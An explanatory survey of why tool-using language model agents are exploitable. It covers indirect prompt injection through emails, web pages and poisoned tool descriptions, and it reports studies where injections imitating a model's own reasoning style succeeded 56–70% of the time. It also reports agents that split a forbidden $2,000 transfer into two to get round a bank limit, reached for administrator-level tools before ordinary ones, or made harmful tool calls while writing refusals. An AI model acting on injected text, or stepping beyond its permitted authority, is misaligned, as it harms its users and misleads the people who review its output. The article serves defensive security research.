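# What makes tool-using language model agents exploitable by attackers

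## How a tool-using agent works and where an attacker gets in

A language model agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks by calling tools. A tool is a function that the program runs when the model calls it, for example to search a mailbox, execute a command on a computer or pay a bill. Agents write software, browse the web and handle email. Much of the text they process comes from strangers, and they act with their users' permissions, so an attacker who gets the right text into an agent can sometimes make it act against its user. An agent's exploitability is how easily an attacker with a given kind of access can make it cause a given harm.

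An agent has two main parts. The backbone model is the language model itself. The harness is the ordinary software around it, which builds the model's prompts, runs its tool calls and sets its permissions. Some authors call the harness a scaffold, a framework or an orchestration layer.

### One request, step by step

An email assistant might have two tools, one that searches the mailbox and one that sends messages. Its user might ask it to summarize the morning's mail and send Dana the date of the next meeting.

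The harness first builds the context, which is all the text the model will receive. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the context contains general instructions, a definition of every available tool, a description of the permissions in force, some details of the local environment and, at the end, the user's message (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). Software then converts the text into tokens, the numbered fragments that a language model takes in and produces.

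From these the model produces new tokens, which form either a reply to the user or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. Here the sensible output is a call to the search tool. Nothing has happened in the mailbox yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says the model "never runs anything on its own"; the developer's code, or for some tools the model provider's servers, must run the operation. The harness runs the search, appends the emails it finds to the context, and sends the full context back to the model. The model now has the meeting date and produces a call to the send tool, which the harness also runs. On the next pass the model writes its summary with no tool call, and the loop ends. Bolin notes that a coding agent can go through this loop hundreds of times on a single request.

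*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop formally. The model is a function *m* from contexts to outputs, so its output at step *t* is *O*ₜ = *m*(*C*ₜ). A processing function in the harness takes this output and the old context, runs any tool call, and returns the next context. The model keeps no memory of its own between steps, so an attacker who leaves the model and the harness alone can change the next output only by changing *C*ₜ. The paper defines a vulnerability of the model as one that lets someone with partial control over the context manipulate the output or alter the agent's course. Unless the harness trims or summarises it, text that has entered the context stays there, so an email that the assistant fetched on the first pass is still present when the model produces the call that sends mail.

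### Why a stranger's email can work as an instruction

The harness labels the parts of the context. Each item in a Codex prompt has a role, which Bolin lists from highest to lowest priority as system, developer, user and assistant. Many agents have another role for tool output. But the labels are also tokens in the same sequence as everything else. The programmer Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that all of it gets "glued together into a sequence of tokens".

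Older systems also mixed commands with data, but engineers found ways to separate them. The telephone network once carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a whistle could work as a command. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts how a redesign in the 1980s moved the commands to a separate channel, after which whistling did nothing. In SQL injection, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats the typed text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that current language models have no equivalent safeguard inside them, because they only predict the next token from the text so far.

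*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible when a model maps instructions and data into the same vector space and nothing enforces a separation between them. The proof rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't establish how often attacks succeed. Developers train models to give more weight to some roles than to others, and this training can work well against familiar attacks. When Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell planted standard injections in a web page for *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), all but one of the models they tested obeyed at most 2% of the time.

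The same models did much worse, at 56–70%, when the planted text imitated the style of their own reasoning. To find out why, Ye and colleagues trained small classifiers on a model's internal activity, using identical passages inside different role labels so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. When they applied the classifiers to an ordinary conversation, passages of the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as the user's. In that model, style determined the role that the classifiers detected, and the label had little effect. The measure also predicted the success of more standard injections. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attackers succeeded 2% of the time where the classifiers detected the least role confusion and 70% where they detected the most.

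Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, by analogy with SQL injection. At the time, most people pictured a user trying to trick a chatbot. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, pointed out that the attacker need not be the user, and introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for instructions that an attacker places in content a model is likely to retrieve. They demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser, including text the user could not see. They also foresaw attacks by email, which let the attacker send the text directly instead of waiting for someone to visit a page.

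### Who the attacker is and what they control

An indirect attacker is an outsider. For the email assistant, this could be anyone who knows the user's address. The attacker controls the contents of one message, but not the user's request, the harness or the tools. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest that put contestants in this position. They wrote an email to a simulated assistant and tried to make it send a message the user had not asked for. They knew roughly what the send tool looked like but not its exact name. They could not see the model's output, but the organisers told them which parts of the attack had worked.

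In a direct attack, the attacker is the agent's user, who controls the whole request and can rephrase it after every failure. The victim is someone else, such as the company operating the agent or the target of a fraud. Two widely used benchmarks differ in whether the user is the attacker. As *StepGuard* (2026) describes them, AgentDojo places attacks in data that an agent's tools return while it does legitimate work, and AgentHarm consists of openly malicious requests that a safe agent should refuse. A model has to ignore instructions from the wrong source to resist the attacks in AgentDojo, and refuse its own user to resist those in AgentHarm. Developers often call training for either skill "safety training", but a model can be good at one and poor at the other.

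A third kind of attacker supplies the tools. Many agents take outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting them. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the attack. In tool poisoning, the attacker alters a tool's description or input format. In the other version, the attacker gets a malicious server, with its own tools, added to the agent's set. Bazinska and colleagues reasonably class poisoned tool definitions as indirect attacks, since the text does not come from the user. But a tool supplier has very different access from someone who sends an email. An email reaches the model only if the harness fetches it, whereas a tool's description can enter the context of every task for which the harness lists the tool. Whoever hosts the tool also controls what it returns.

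Tool descriptions reach the model before it has used any tool, and *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) observes that they can influence which tool it picks. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification (2025) says that developers should treat these descriptions as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and that applications must get the user's consent before running any tool. *Jumping the line* (2025), from the security firm Trail of Bits, objects that this consent comes too late, because a malicious description has already influenced the model by the time the user approves a call.

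### Three factors

Whether an attacker's text leads to harm depends on what the tools can do, the model's reasoning and training, and the invocation logic, which is everything that decides whether a tool call happens.

An agent's tools limit the damage an attacker can do through it. An assistant that can search mail but not send it, for example, cannot forward anyone's password. A tool's privilege is how much it may read, change or send. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can reach. Willison's rule for preventing data theft is that no agent should combine all three of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out.

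An agent's backbone model turns a context into an output, and two models can respond differently to the same planted email. They may differ in safety training or in whether they run in a reasoning mode, where the model writes out intermediate thinking before it answers or acts.

The invocation logic is split between the model and the harness. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) uses "tool admission" for the model's decision to call a tool, made before it has seen what the tool returns, and measures this separately from what the model writes. In tests of seven small open-weight models, 33.6% of the calls made in response to harmful requests were accompanied by a written refusal, so anyone reading only the replies would have counted those cases as safe.

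Then the harness decides whether to run the call. It may run every call automatically, as the software documented in Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)* does. Anthropic directs developers who want human approval to write their own loop instead. A harness can also require approval for only some tools. A post on the protocol's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), suggests that a harness might approve a tool automatically if a trusted server labels it read-only, and ask the user first if the label marks it as destructive. Human approval helps only if the user examines the call carefully, and Trail of Bits warns that a user working in an unfamiliar programming language is unlikely to spot a harmful addition to a plausible command.

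### Counting successes

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. This definition does not specify what counts as an attempt.

Suppose a tester picks 10 harmful goals for the email assistant and writes 20 emails for each, 200 in all. A filter in the harness removes 80 of them. The model receives the other 120 and calls the send tool for 30 of them. Twelve of those calls do what the attacker wanted, and they cover 6 of the 10 goals.

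| The tester divides by | Successes | Total | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| all emails sent | 12 | 200 | 6% |
| emails that reached the model | 12 | 120 | 10% |
| cases in which the model called the send tool | 12 | 30 | 40% |
| goals, if one working email is enough | 6 | 10 | 60% |

The agent is the same in every row. The 6% figure is for the whole system against a single email, the 10% figure excludes the filter, and the 60% figure is for a persistent attacker with 20 tries per goal.

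In real data, the attack success rate also varies widely with what is counted. The first phase of the contest that Abdelnabi and colleagues ran drew about 371,000 submissions. About 3,000 of them, or under 1%, got past the defences and made the assistant send the right text to the right address. Including submissions that a detector flagged but that still produced the correct call from the model raises the count to about 24,000, or between 6% and 7%. The rate was higher when measured by team on the level where contestants had to extract a figure from someone else's email and the assistant used GPT-4o-mini. Between 17% and 60% of the teams that tried that level eventually succeeded, depending on the defence.

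Attackers succeed more often than single attempts do, largely because they can try repeatedly. If each try works with probability *p* and the tries are independent, at least one of *k* tries works with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) works through a case with 392 tries, where a 1% chance per try becomes 98% overall. The number 392 comes from a published comparison of two attacks on a chatbot, which reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The first attack counted as successful if any of 392 responses succeeded, while the second had one response per request. Both percentages may be accurate, but they do not show which attack is better.

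An attack success rate should be reported alongside utility, the share of legitimate tasks the agent still completes. An assistant that refuses every request would have an attack success rate of 0% but would complete no legitimate tasks. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, report utility both with no attack present and under attack, where a case counts only if the agent finishes the user's task without harmful side effects. If the invented assistant handles 45 of 50 ordinary requests, its utility without attack is 90%. If it completes the user's task without harmful side effects in 140 of the 200 attacked cases, its utility under attack is 70%. A low attack success rate can also reflect low ability. Among the models of 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found the more capable ones easier to attack, and suggested that weak models often failed at the attacker's task even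 when the injection had worked.

### Harm without an attacker

An email assistant can do damage without being attacked, for instance by sending the meeting date to the wrong Dana. Bazinska and colleagues distinguish such failures from security, which they define by an adversary's ability to exploit the agent where it is deployed. The two need different measurements because an accident rate is an average over the requests users happen to make, while an attacker searches for one input that makes the agent fail and can then reuse it. An agent that almost never errs in ordinary work may therefore still be easy to exploit, and an agent that makes many mistakes may still be hard to steer towards a particular one.

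There are several kinds of evidence on the three factors. Theory can establish what is possible or impossible under stated assumptions, and controlled experiments change one factor while holding the others constant. Competitions and benchmarks compare many models, usually without showing why they differ. Incident reports and tests of deployed agents show that an attack works on a real product, but seldom how often it works. Trials that remove a factor, such as a tool or a permission, come closest to showing what that factor contributed.

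## Theories of how the factors combine

Several arguments predict, without testing, which agents an attacker can exploit. Most concern permissions and build on two ideas that are decades older than language models.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out the principle of least privilege, that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They valued it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. An email assistant that only summarises mail, for example, should have no tool for sending or deleting it. Saltzer and Schroeder did not regard their design principles as absolute rules. A design that violated one needed careful review, which might find the violation harmless.

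Least privilege gives little protection when someone can get a program to use a permission it needs for its own work for their purposes instead. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler had permission to write files in its home directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive their debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it.

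Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, its own licence and its user, and no way to specify which applied to a given file. His solution was the capability, a token that identifies a resource and authorises its use. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user without access to the billing file could not direct output to it.

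An email assistant is in a similar position, since it holds its user's authority while it reads strangers' mail. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three differences from the older case: a model's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt, the authority passes through a chain of people, agents and services, and the attacker's request arrives inside a document or tool result instead of as an explicit call. The last difference makes the problem harder, because Hardy's compiler received the file name as a separate input.

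*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines an agent as a confused deputy when it accesses a resource that it is permitted to access but its user is not. Its example is an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salaries and gets them because the agent can read the personnel database. The definition covers this kind of direct attack, but not a stranger's email that makes an assistant forward its user's mail, because the user is entitled to read and forward that mail. A harness that checked the user's permissions before every call would therefore stop the salary request but allow the forwarding. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the related point that a valid credential does not establish which actions are authorised.

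### The lethal trifecta

Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Each has its own part in a theft. The untrusted content carries the attacker's instructions to the model, the private data is what the attacker wants, and the outgoing channel delivers it. An email assistant can have any of eight combinations:

| Private data | Untrusted content | Way to send data out | Version of the assistant | What a stranger's email could cause |
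|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | Rewords text that the user types in | Nothing |
| yes | no | no | Searches mail from trusted colleagues | Nothing |
| no | yes | no | Summarises messages to a public enquiries address | A misleading summary |
| no | no | yes | Sends messages that the user dictates | Nothing |
| yes | yes | no | Searches the whole mailbox but cannot send | A misleading answer |
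| yes | no | yes | Reads and answers mail from trusted colleagues | Nothing |
| no | yes | yes | Answers public enquiries, with no access to other mail | Spam or fraud sent from the user's address |
| yes | yes | yes | Reads the whole mailbox and sends mail | Theft of the user's mail |

Only the last version allows the theft, but it is hard to verify a "no" in the table. For example, a trusted colleague may forward a stranger's message, and removing the send tool may leave other ways to send data out. Willison includes any tool that can load an image, make a web request or show the user a link to click. He adds that people who connect tools from different suppliers can combine all three properties without noticing.

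Restricting where an agent can send data does not fully solve this either. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that a permission system cannot prevent leaks through an authorised channel that outsiders can see if the system ignores both the content and the amount of data passing through it. For example, an assistant that may write only to a team calendar can still leak data if outsiders can see the calendar. Designers who leave such a channel open must also check the content.

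### From theft to damage

The trifecta covers only the release of data, not its destruction. Suppose the assistant that can search the whole mailbox but cannot send mail also gets a tool for deleting it. A stranger's email might then cause the assistant to empty the mailbox, although no data leaves and the assistant still has only two of the three properties. Saltzer and Schroeder treated unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification and denial of use as separate kinds of security violation, and noted that an intruder can modify information without seeing it.

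Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) keeps untrusted input as one property and widens the other two. Access to private data expands to include access to sensitive systems, and the ability to send data out becomes the ability to communicate externally or change state. Under these definitions, the assistant with the delete tool has all three properties. Meta recommends that an agent have at most two in a session, which lasts as long as one context. If a task needs all three, a person should approve the agent's actions, or the developer should have another reliable way to validate them.

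Meta describes three ways for its example email agent to comply. The agent can process mail only from trusted senders, or work in a test environment with nothing sensitive in it. The third way is to let it read everything but send only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. An agent may also change configuration within a session. For example, it might browse the web without access to internal systems, then gain that access after permanently losing the ability to communicate.

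Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because it covered more than data theft, but he objected that Meta's diagram marked an agent with untrusted input and the power to change state as "safe". He thought such an agent could do harm even without access to anything private. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" included any system that mattered to the user's security, so an agent without access to any of these could change only things like the contents of a sandbox. Meta relabelled the pairings "lower risk".

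With this reply, the rule still holds, but applying it requires a judgement about what is sensitive. The assistant that answers public enquiries has no private data, yet it can send fraudulent messages in its user's name. It complies with the rule only if its outgoing mail account does not count as a sensitive system. Meta warns that compliance is not sufficient against other threats, such as an agent's own mistakes, and that users may approve a warning without reading it.

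### The model and the software around it

These rules describe what the whole agent can do. To study the backbone model separately, Bazinska and colleagues define an agent as an algorithm *A*ₘ,𝒻 made from a model *m* and processing components *f*. These components turn the user's request into the first context, process each output, run tool calls, decide when to stop, and prepare the final response.

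Since the model's output depends only on the current context, a tester can freeze the agent at one step, insert an attack into the context, and give that context to many models without rebuilding the mailbox or running the rest of the task. Because *f* and the context stay the same, differences in the outputs come from the models. Bazinska and colleagues built their b³ benchmark on this principle and represent a longer attack as a chain of such steps.

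In this scheme, an attacker exploits the model whenever the inserted text changes its output. This criterion is so broad that an assistant that merely warned its user about a suspicious email would meet it, so a test also needs to score how close the output comes to the attacker's goal. Even then, the result applies only to *m*. Bazinska and colleagues note that *f* is crucial to the security of a real agent, for example because it can restrict the agent's actions. They also note that a call to a commercial model may include the provider's own filters, which blurs the boundary between *m* and *f*.

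The 6% attack success rate in the previous section's invented test is the product of three fractions. These are the share of emails that passed the filter (120/200), the share of those that led to a call (30/120), and the share of those that did what the attacker wanted (12/30). If any fraction is zero, so is the product. But changing one fraction can also change the others. For instance, a stricter filter might remove the crudest emails and leave a set that deceives the model more often.

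### Entries and impacts

A theory of exploitability also needs a list of the attacks it should cover. In *AgentCanary*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) object to lists that mix how an attack gets in with the harm it does. They separate five risk entries from seven risk impacts in a matrix of 35 cells.

The entries are the user's own messages, untrusted external content, compromised tools or skills (add-on packages that extend an agent), persistent memory, and the agent's intrinsic failures. The impacts are damage to the local environment, loss of data, contamination of the agent's memory or skills, loss of control over the system, network attacks, business abuse such as fraud, and unauthorised financial transactions. Intrinsic failures happen without an attacker, so 28 of the 35 cells describe attacks. Data theft through a stranger's email, the usual example of the trifecta, is one of those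 28.

Contaminated memory appears on both axes, as an impact when an attacker's email causes the agent to store a malicious rule, and as an entry when a later task begins with that rule already stored. It could also get around Meta's limit of two properties per session. An agent might read a stranger's email in one session and use private data in the next. It would never have all three properties at once, but its memory would carry the attacker's text from one session to the other. To prevent this, the harness would have to treat such memories as untrusted input.

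Li and colleagues use the matrix to design tests and do not claim that the attacks in its cells are all equally common or feasible. The matrix can show that a benchmark has no test of, say, financial harm through a compromised tool, but not whether that attack would work on a given agent.

### Permissions that combine across agents

Dangerous permissions may also be spread over several agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives the example of a user who asks one agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. The agent reads a message that requests a payment and passes the request to a finance agent without saying that the task was limited to reading. The finance agent has valid credentials and pays. The payment service can verify which agent is calling but cannot detect that a stranger's text led to the call.

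Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that least privilege is insufficient here because reviewers usually examine permissions one at a time. He proposes to examine everything an agent could do directly or through agents it can influence. His method starts with a tree of the organisation's resources and a distance between actions on them, called the blast radius:

*d*(*a*, *b*) = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

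*D* is the depth in the tree of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and *F* is a multiplier from 1 to 2 that rises with their sensitivity. In Parisel's example, the smallest unit containing both a finance resource and an engineering resource is at depth 1, so with a multiplier of 1.75, their distance is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22. For resources in separate halves of the company, that unit is the root, at depth 0, and the distance is 1.75 × 1/2, or about 0.88.

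Parisel then draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write to something the second reads, or if the two can message each other. In either case, the largest distance between their relevant actions must also reach a chosen threshold. An agent's effective autonomy consists of its own actions and those of every agent it can reach by following arrows.

A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions. No agent's effective autonomy may contain two actions farther apart than a set limit. The organisation must have explicitly authorised every arrow linking one agent to another. No two linked agents may combine in certain forbidden ways, such as one approving access that the other then uses. With a limit of 0.5, an agent that can write audit evidence and read legal records breaks the first condition, because those actions are about 0.88 apart. A finance agent and an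 engineering agent that share a queue for signing approvals each stay within the limit, but together they break the third condition because one can authorise what the other does.

This method screens designs, and Parisel supports it with a worked example, not tests on running agents. He cautions that an arrow does not prove that data or commands flow between two agents. The threshold can also hide real channels. In his example, an exchange confined to neighbouring finance resources scores about 0.01 and gets no arrow, although an attacker's text could travel through it. Parisel leaves such local risks to ordinary least-privilege controls.

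### Necessary and sufficient conditions

The three properties of the trifecta are not strictly sufficient for theft, although Willison writes that an attacker can "easily trick" an agent that has all of them. The model may ignore the attacker's text, or the user may reject the call. The trifecta is closer to a necessary condition for theft by indirect prompt injection, but other thefts do not require it. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an image-generation skill with hidden code that steals the user's login key, and the model need not read any malicious text for this to happen.

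*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) proposes a wider necessary condition. Any injection that does real harm must either move private data to an unauthorised destination or trigger a capability that the agent was not granted. Qu and colleagues give a counterexample to this too. Flattering text inside a scientific paper might bias an agent that reviews it, making the review wrong even though the agent leaks nothing and uses only the tools it should. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) found a similar limit in an agent for writing medical reports, which it tested after a redesign that reduced the agent's privileges. Attacks through data fields still succeeded in 25% of trials, and the paper concludes that least privilege does not determine whether a model follows planted text within its legitimate task.

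Qu and colleagues argue that four properties are together sufficient for security. Every action must trace back to an instruction from the user, sensitive data must not flow to unauthorised places, tools must do only what they declare, and irrelevant text must not alter the agent's judgement. They write the last property as *J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ *δ*) = *J*(*q*, *d*), where *J* is the agent's decision on request *q* and data *d*, and *δ* is an addition that would not change the correct answer. They reason that an agent's only operations are reasoning, constructing a call and executing one, and that the four properties block every way an attacker could corrupt these operations. None of the 11 defences they examined provides all four.

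The argument applies to harm to an honest user but not to direct attacks, since an agent that faithfully carries out a fraudster's request may satisfy all four properties. The condition on judgement is hard to check, because the tester must know the correct answer to tell which additions are irrelevant.

The permission rules avoid this difficulty because they are designed for the worst case. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* allows for a model that cooperates fully with the attacker, so its guarantee holds for any model, however poorly trained. But designers cannot use the theory to tell which of two models is safer in the same harness, and it may rule out useful agents whose models would have resisted an attack.

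### What a perfectly resistant model would change

If a model obeyed instructions only from its user and the developer, an agent built on it could have the whole trifecta without exposing its user to theft by injected instructions. Meta allows for this, since it proposes its rule only until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

Permissions would still matter with such a model. A malicious tool could still steal data while it ran, and an employee could still ask for salary data that the agent should withhold. An email with a false meeting date could mislead the model without containing any instruction. Even Qu and colleagues' condition on judgement would not prevent this, because the date is relevant to the task. Least privilege would also still limit the damage from accidents, which was its original purpose.

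The usual reply is that no model has shown perfect resistance. Meta calls prompt injection an unsolved weakness in all language models, and OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, also called it unsolved in October 2025, as quoted by Willison. Willison also describes a study from that month in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. The results concern particular defences and do not prove that a resistant model is impossible, but they are a good reason to distrust low attack success rates measured on fixed sets of attacks.

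Testing cannot establish perfect resistance. If 1,000 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3% per attempt, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who made another 1,000 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance would be higher if the attacker's attempts were better than the tester's.

Partial resistance is still worth having. In the invented test, a model that made the harmful call for 1% of the emails it received, instead of 25%, would reduce the overall attack success rate from 6% to 0.24% if nothing else changed. But an attacker who sent 1,000 such emails would still have about a 91% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent. Removing every way to send data out would prevent the theft no matter how many emails the attacker sent.

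## Experiments that vary what the tools can do

An agent's tools limit what it can do, and they may also change how its model responds to a request. Researchers can test this by giving a model the same request several times and changing only the tools.

### The same request with and without a transfer tool

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) simulated a bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a rule against splitting larger payments to get around it. They asked two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, to move money in three settings. In one setting, the model could only reply in text. In the other two, it had a transfer tool, and the bank allowed forbidden transfers in one and blocked them in the other. Each model received 50 prompts of each of five types in every setting, for a total of 1,500 runs.

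The table shows how often each model attempted or completed a forbidden transfer when it had the tool.

| Type of prompt | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63% | 0% |
| Ambiguity (calls the transfer an internal adjustment) | 85% | 76% |
| Complexity (requires arithmetic first) | 82% | 57% |
| Authority (claims an administrator's override) | 44% | 26% |
| Utility (describes an emergency) | 12% | 18% |

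Without tools, Llama never gave advice that broke the rules. In one published example, a model without tools refused to transfer $2,000 because of the limit, but with the tool it made two transfers of $1,000. Yu, Carroll and Bentley conclude that access to tools makes models behave less safely.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because it sets what a model wrote in one setting against what it did in another. A model without a transfer tool cannot make a forbidden transfer, so the researchers scored the text-only runs by the advice the model gave. The contrast is still informative for Llama, which gave no bad advice in text but broke the rules in most baseline runs with the tool. It is less clear for Mistral. According to the paper's abstract, both models complied perfectly in text, but in its results Mistral's text broke the rules on 2% of authority prompts and 18% of both complexity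 and utility prompts. Its rate on utility prompts was also 18% with tools.

The paper also reports that Llama attempted forbidden transfers on 82% of complexity prompts but completed them on only 41%, and attributes the difference to blocking. Blocking cannot explain it, because the 41% comes from the setting in which the bank let violations through. The gap may instead come from dividing both counts by the paper's stated total of 100 runs, which would combine the 50 blocked and 50 unblocked runs. If Llama broke the rules equally often in both settings, in 41 runs of each, it would have attempted forbidden transfers in 82 of the 100 runs and completed them in 41.

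In the published example, the model's first call was for the full $2,000 in the setting where the bank blocked violations, but for $1,000 in the other setting. The models ran at temperature 0, which should make them produce the same output from the same input, and they had received nothing from the bank before the first call. Some unreported difference between the settings may therefore have affected the results.

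Both models are old, from 2023 and 2024, and Mistral 7B is small. Nobody was attacking them, and Llama broke the rules least often on the two types of prompt that most resemble manipulation, claims of special authority and emergencies. The same tool had very different effects on the two models, with baseline rates of 63% and 0%, so the tool alone does not determine the behaviour.

### Choosing a more powerful tool than the task needs

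Most agents have several tools that could do the same job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests which ones agents pick. Its benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 simulated tasks with six tools each, three with ordinary privileges and three with more than the task needs. For example, an agent can enrol a student in a course through the adviser's enrolment system or by forcing the entry as an administrator. Two AI judges and human reviewers checked that every tool could complete its task alone, so an agent never needs a high-privilege one.

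Each ordinary tool returns a temporary error on the first call and works on the second, while the high-privilege tools work immediately. An agent has five turns. Yang and colleagues count its behaviour as over-privileged if it uses a high-privilege tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, both small open-weight models, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Models chose tools that gave them administrator access or skipped a safety check more often than tools that acted on more users or systems than necessary.

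The errors caused much of this. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool first in only 5 tasks, but switched to one after trying a single ordinary tool in 13 tasks and two ordinary tools in 35. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the benchmark on three small models with the errors removed. The rate of choosing high-privilege tools fell from 56.6% to 8.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 63.4% to 6.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

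For Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, Parkinson and colleagues measured a rate of only 12.9%, with or without errors, against the published 55.9%. In their runs, Llama often responded to an error by calling a tool that did not exist, which ended the task. The two studies served the models differently and presented the tools in different orders, and a result that changes this much between them is weak evidence about the model itself.

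Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not reliably make it choose narrower tools. Yang and colleagues tested two models before and after such training. Ministral-8B's harm score on AgentHarm, the benchmark of openly malicious requests, fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its over-privileged rate fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. Qwen2.5-7B's harm score fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, while its over-privileged rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at tool choice worked better. It rewarded models for finishing with ordinary tools and penalised them for switching too early, and it lowered Qwen3-8B's over-privileged rate to 27.0% with little loss on general tests.

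### When the broader option is more convenient

*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on email, online shopping and file management. The agents use skills, which in this paper are written instructions for a kind of task, including what the agent may do. In the first test, the model picks one of 20 skills for a request. To count unread messages, for example, it could pick a skill that lets it read only folder names and counts, or one that lets it manage the whole mailbox. In the second test, the model receives a skill, the skill's full written limits and every tool in that domain, and lists the tools it would call.

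| Test | Lowest failure rate | Highest failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Picking a skill (600 requests) | 35.5% (Claude Opus 4.7) | 52.7% (GPT-5.4) |
| Picking tools within a skill (1,543 requests) | 45.2% (Qwen 3.6-Max) | 66.6% (GPT-5.4) |

Models failed to pick a suitable skill in 3.3% to 16.7% of cases when the wording of the request made the necessary authority fairly explicit, and in 75.3% to 87.3% when it suggested a wider scope than the task needed. In the second test, failure rates were between 75.0% and 97.8% when a broader tool needed fewer details from the model.

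These rates are much higher than those of comparable models on ToolPrivBench, even though FORTIS has no tool errors. Differences in design could explain this. Yang and colleagues removed tasks whose tool descriptions made the high-privilege tools sound better, whereas the broad options in FORTIS deliberately offer convenience. For example, the description of one broad email skill says it can organise messages in bulk "with fewer parameters". Models are prompted to pick a skill that can accomplish the task, with no mention of privilege. If a request suggests a wide scope, a model may also reasonably infer that the user wants a broad skill.

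The scoring is also strict, since a model fails the second test if it lists any tool outside the smallest sufficient set, even a harmless one. On the shopping tasks, no model matched the expected set more than 2.2% of the time, so the answer key may be too narrow. Failures also include empty or unreadable answers. GPT-5.5 failed the first test 51% of the time, and such answers accounted for about 21 of those percentage points. It had the second-highest overall failure rate of the ten models but the lowest rate of picking too powerful a skill, at 30.5%. No tools ran in either test, so the results show only what the models planned to do.

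### Telling the model how powerful its tools are

A model might choose tools badly because it cannot tell which ones are powerful. To test this, Parkinson and colleagues gave eight models the ToolPrivBench tasks with a label on each tool, stating whether it could read, write or administer and rating its privilege from 1 to 10. They compared the labels alone with an instruction to use the least privilege necessary, with the labels and instruction together, and with irrelevant labels that gave response times. The harness did not enforce anything, so the models could ignore the labels.

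The results for Qwen3.5-397B, the largest model for which the paper gives a size, show the general pattern:

| What the model received | Used a high-privilege tool too early | Used one at any point | Finished with ordinary tools only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Response-time labels | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
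| Privilege labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

Privilege labels halved the rate of early use of high-privilege tools, while the irrelevant labels did not reduce it, so the content of the labels mattered. But most of the improvement was only a delay, because with privilege labels the model tended to try each of the three ordinary tools once, get an error each time, and then use a high-privilege tool. The benchmark's main measure does not count this as over-privileged, although retrying any of the ordinary tools would have worked.

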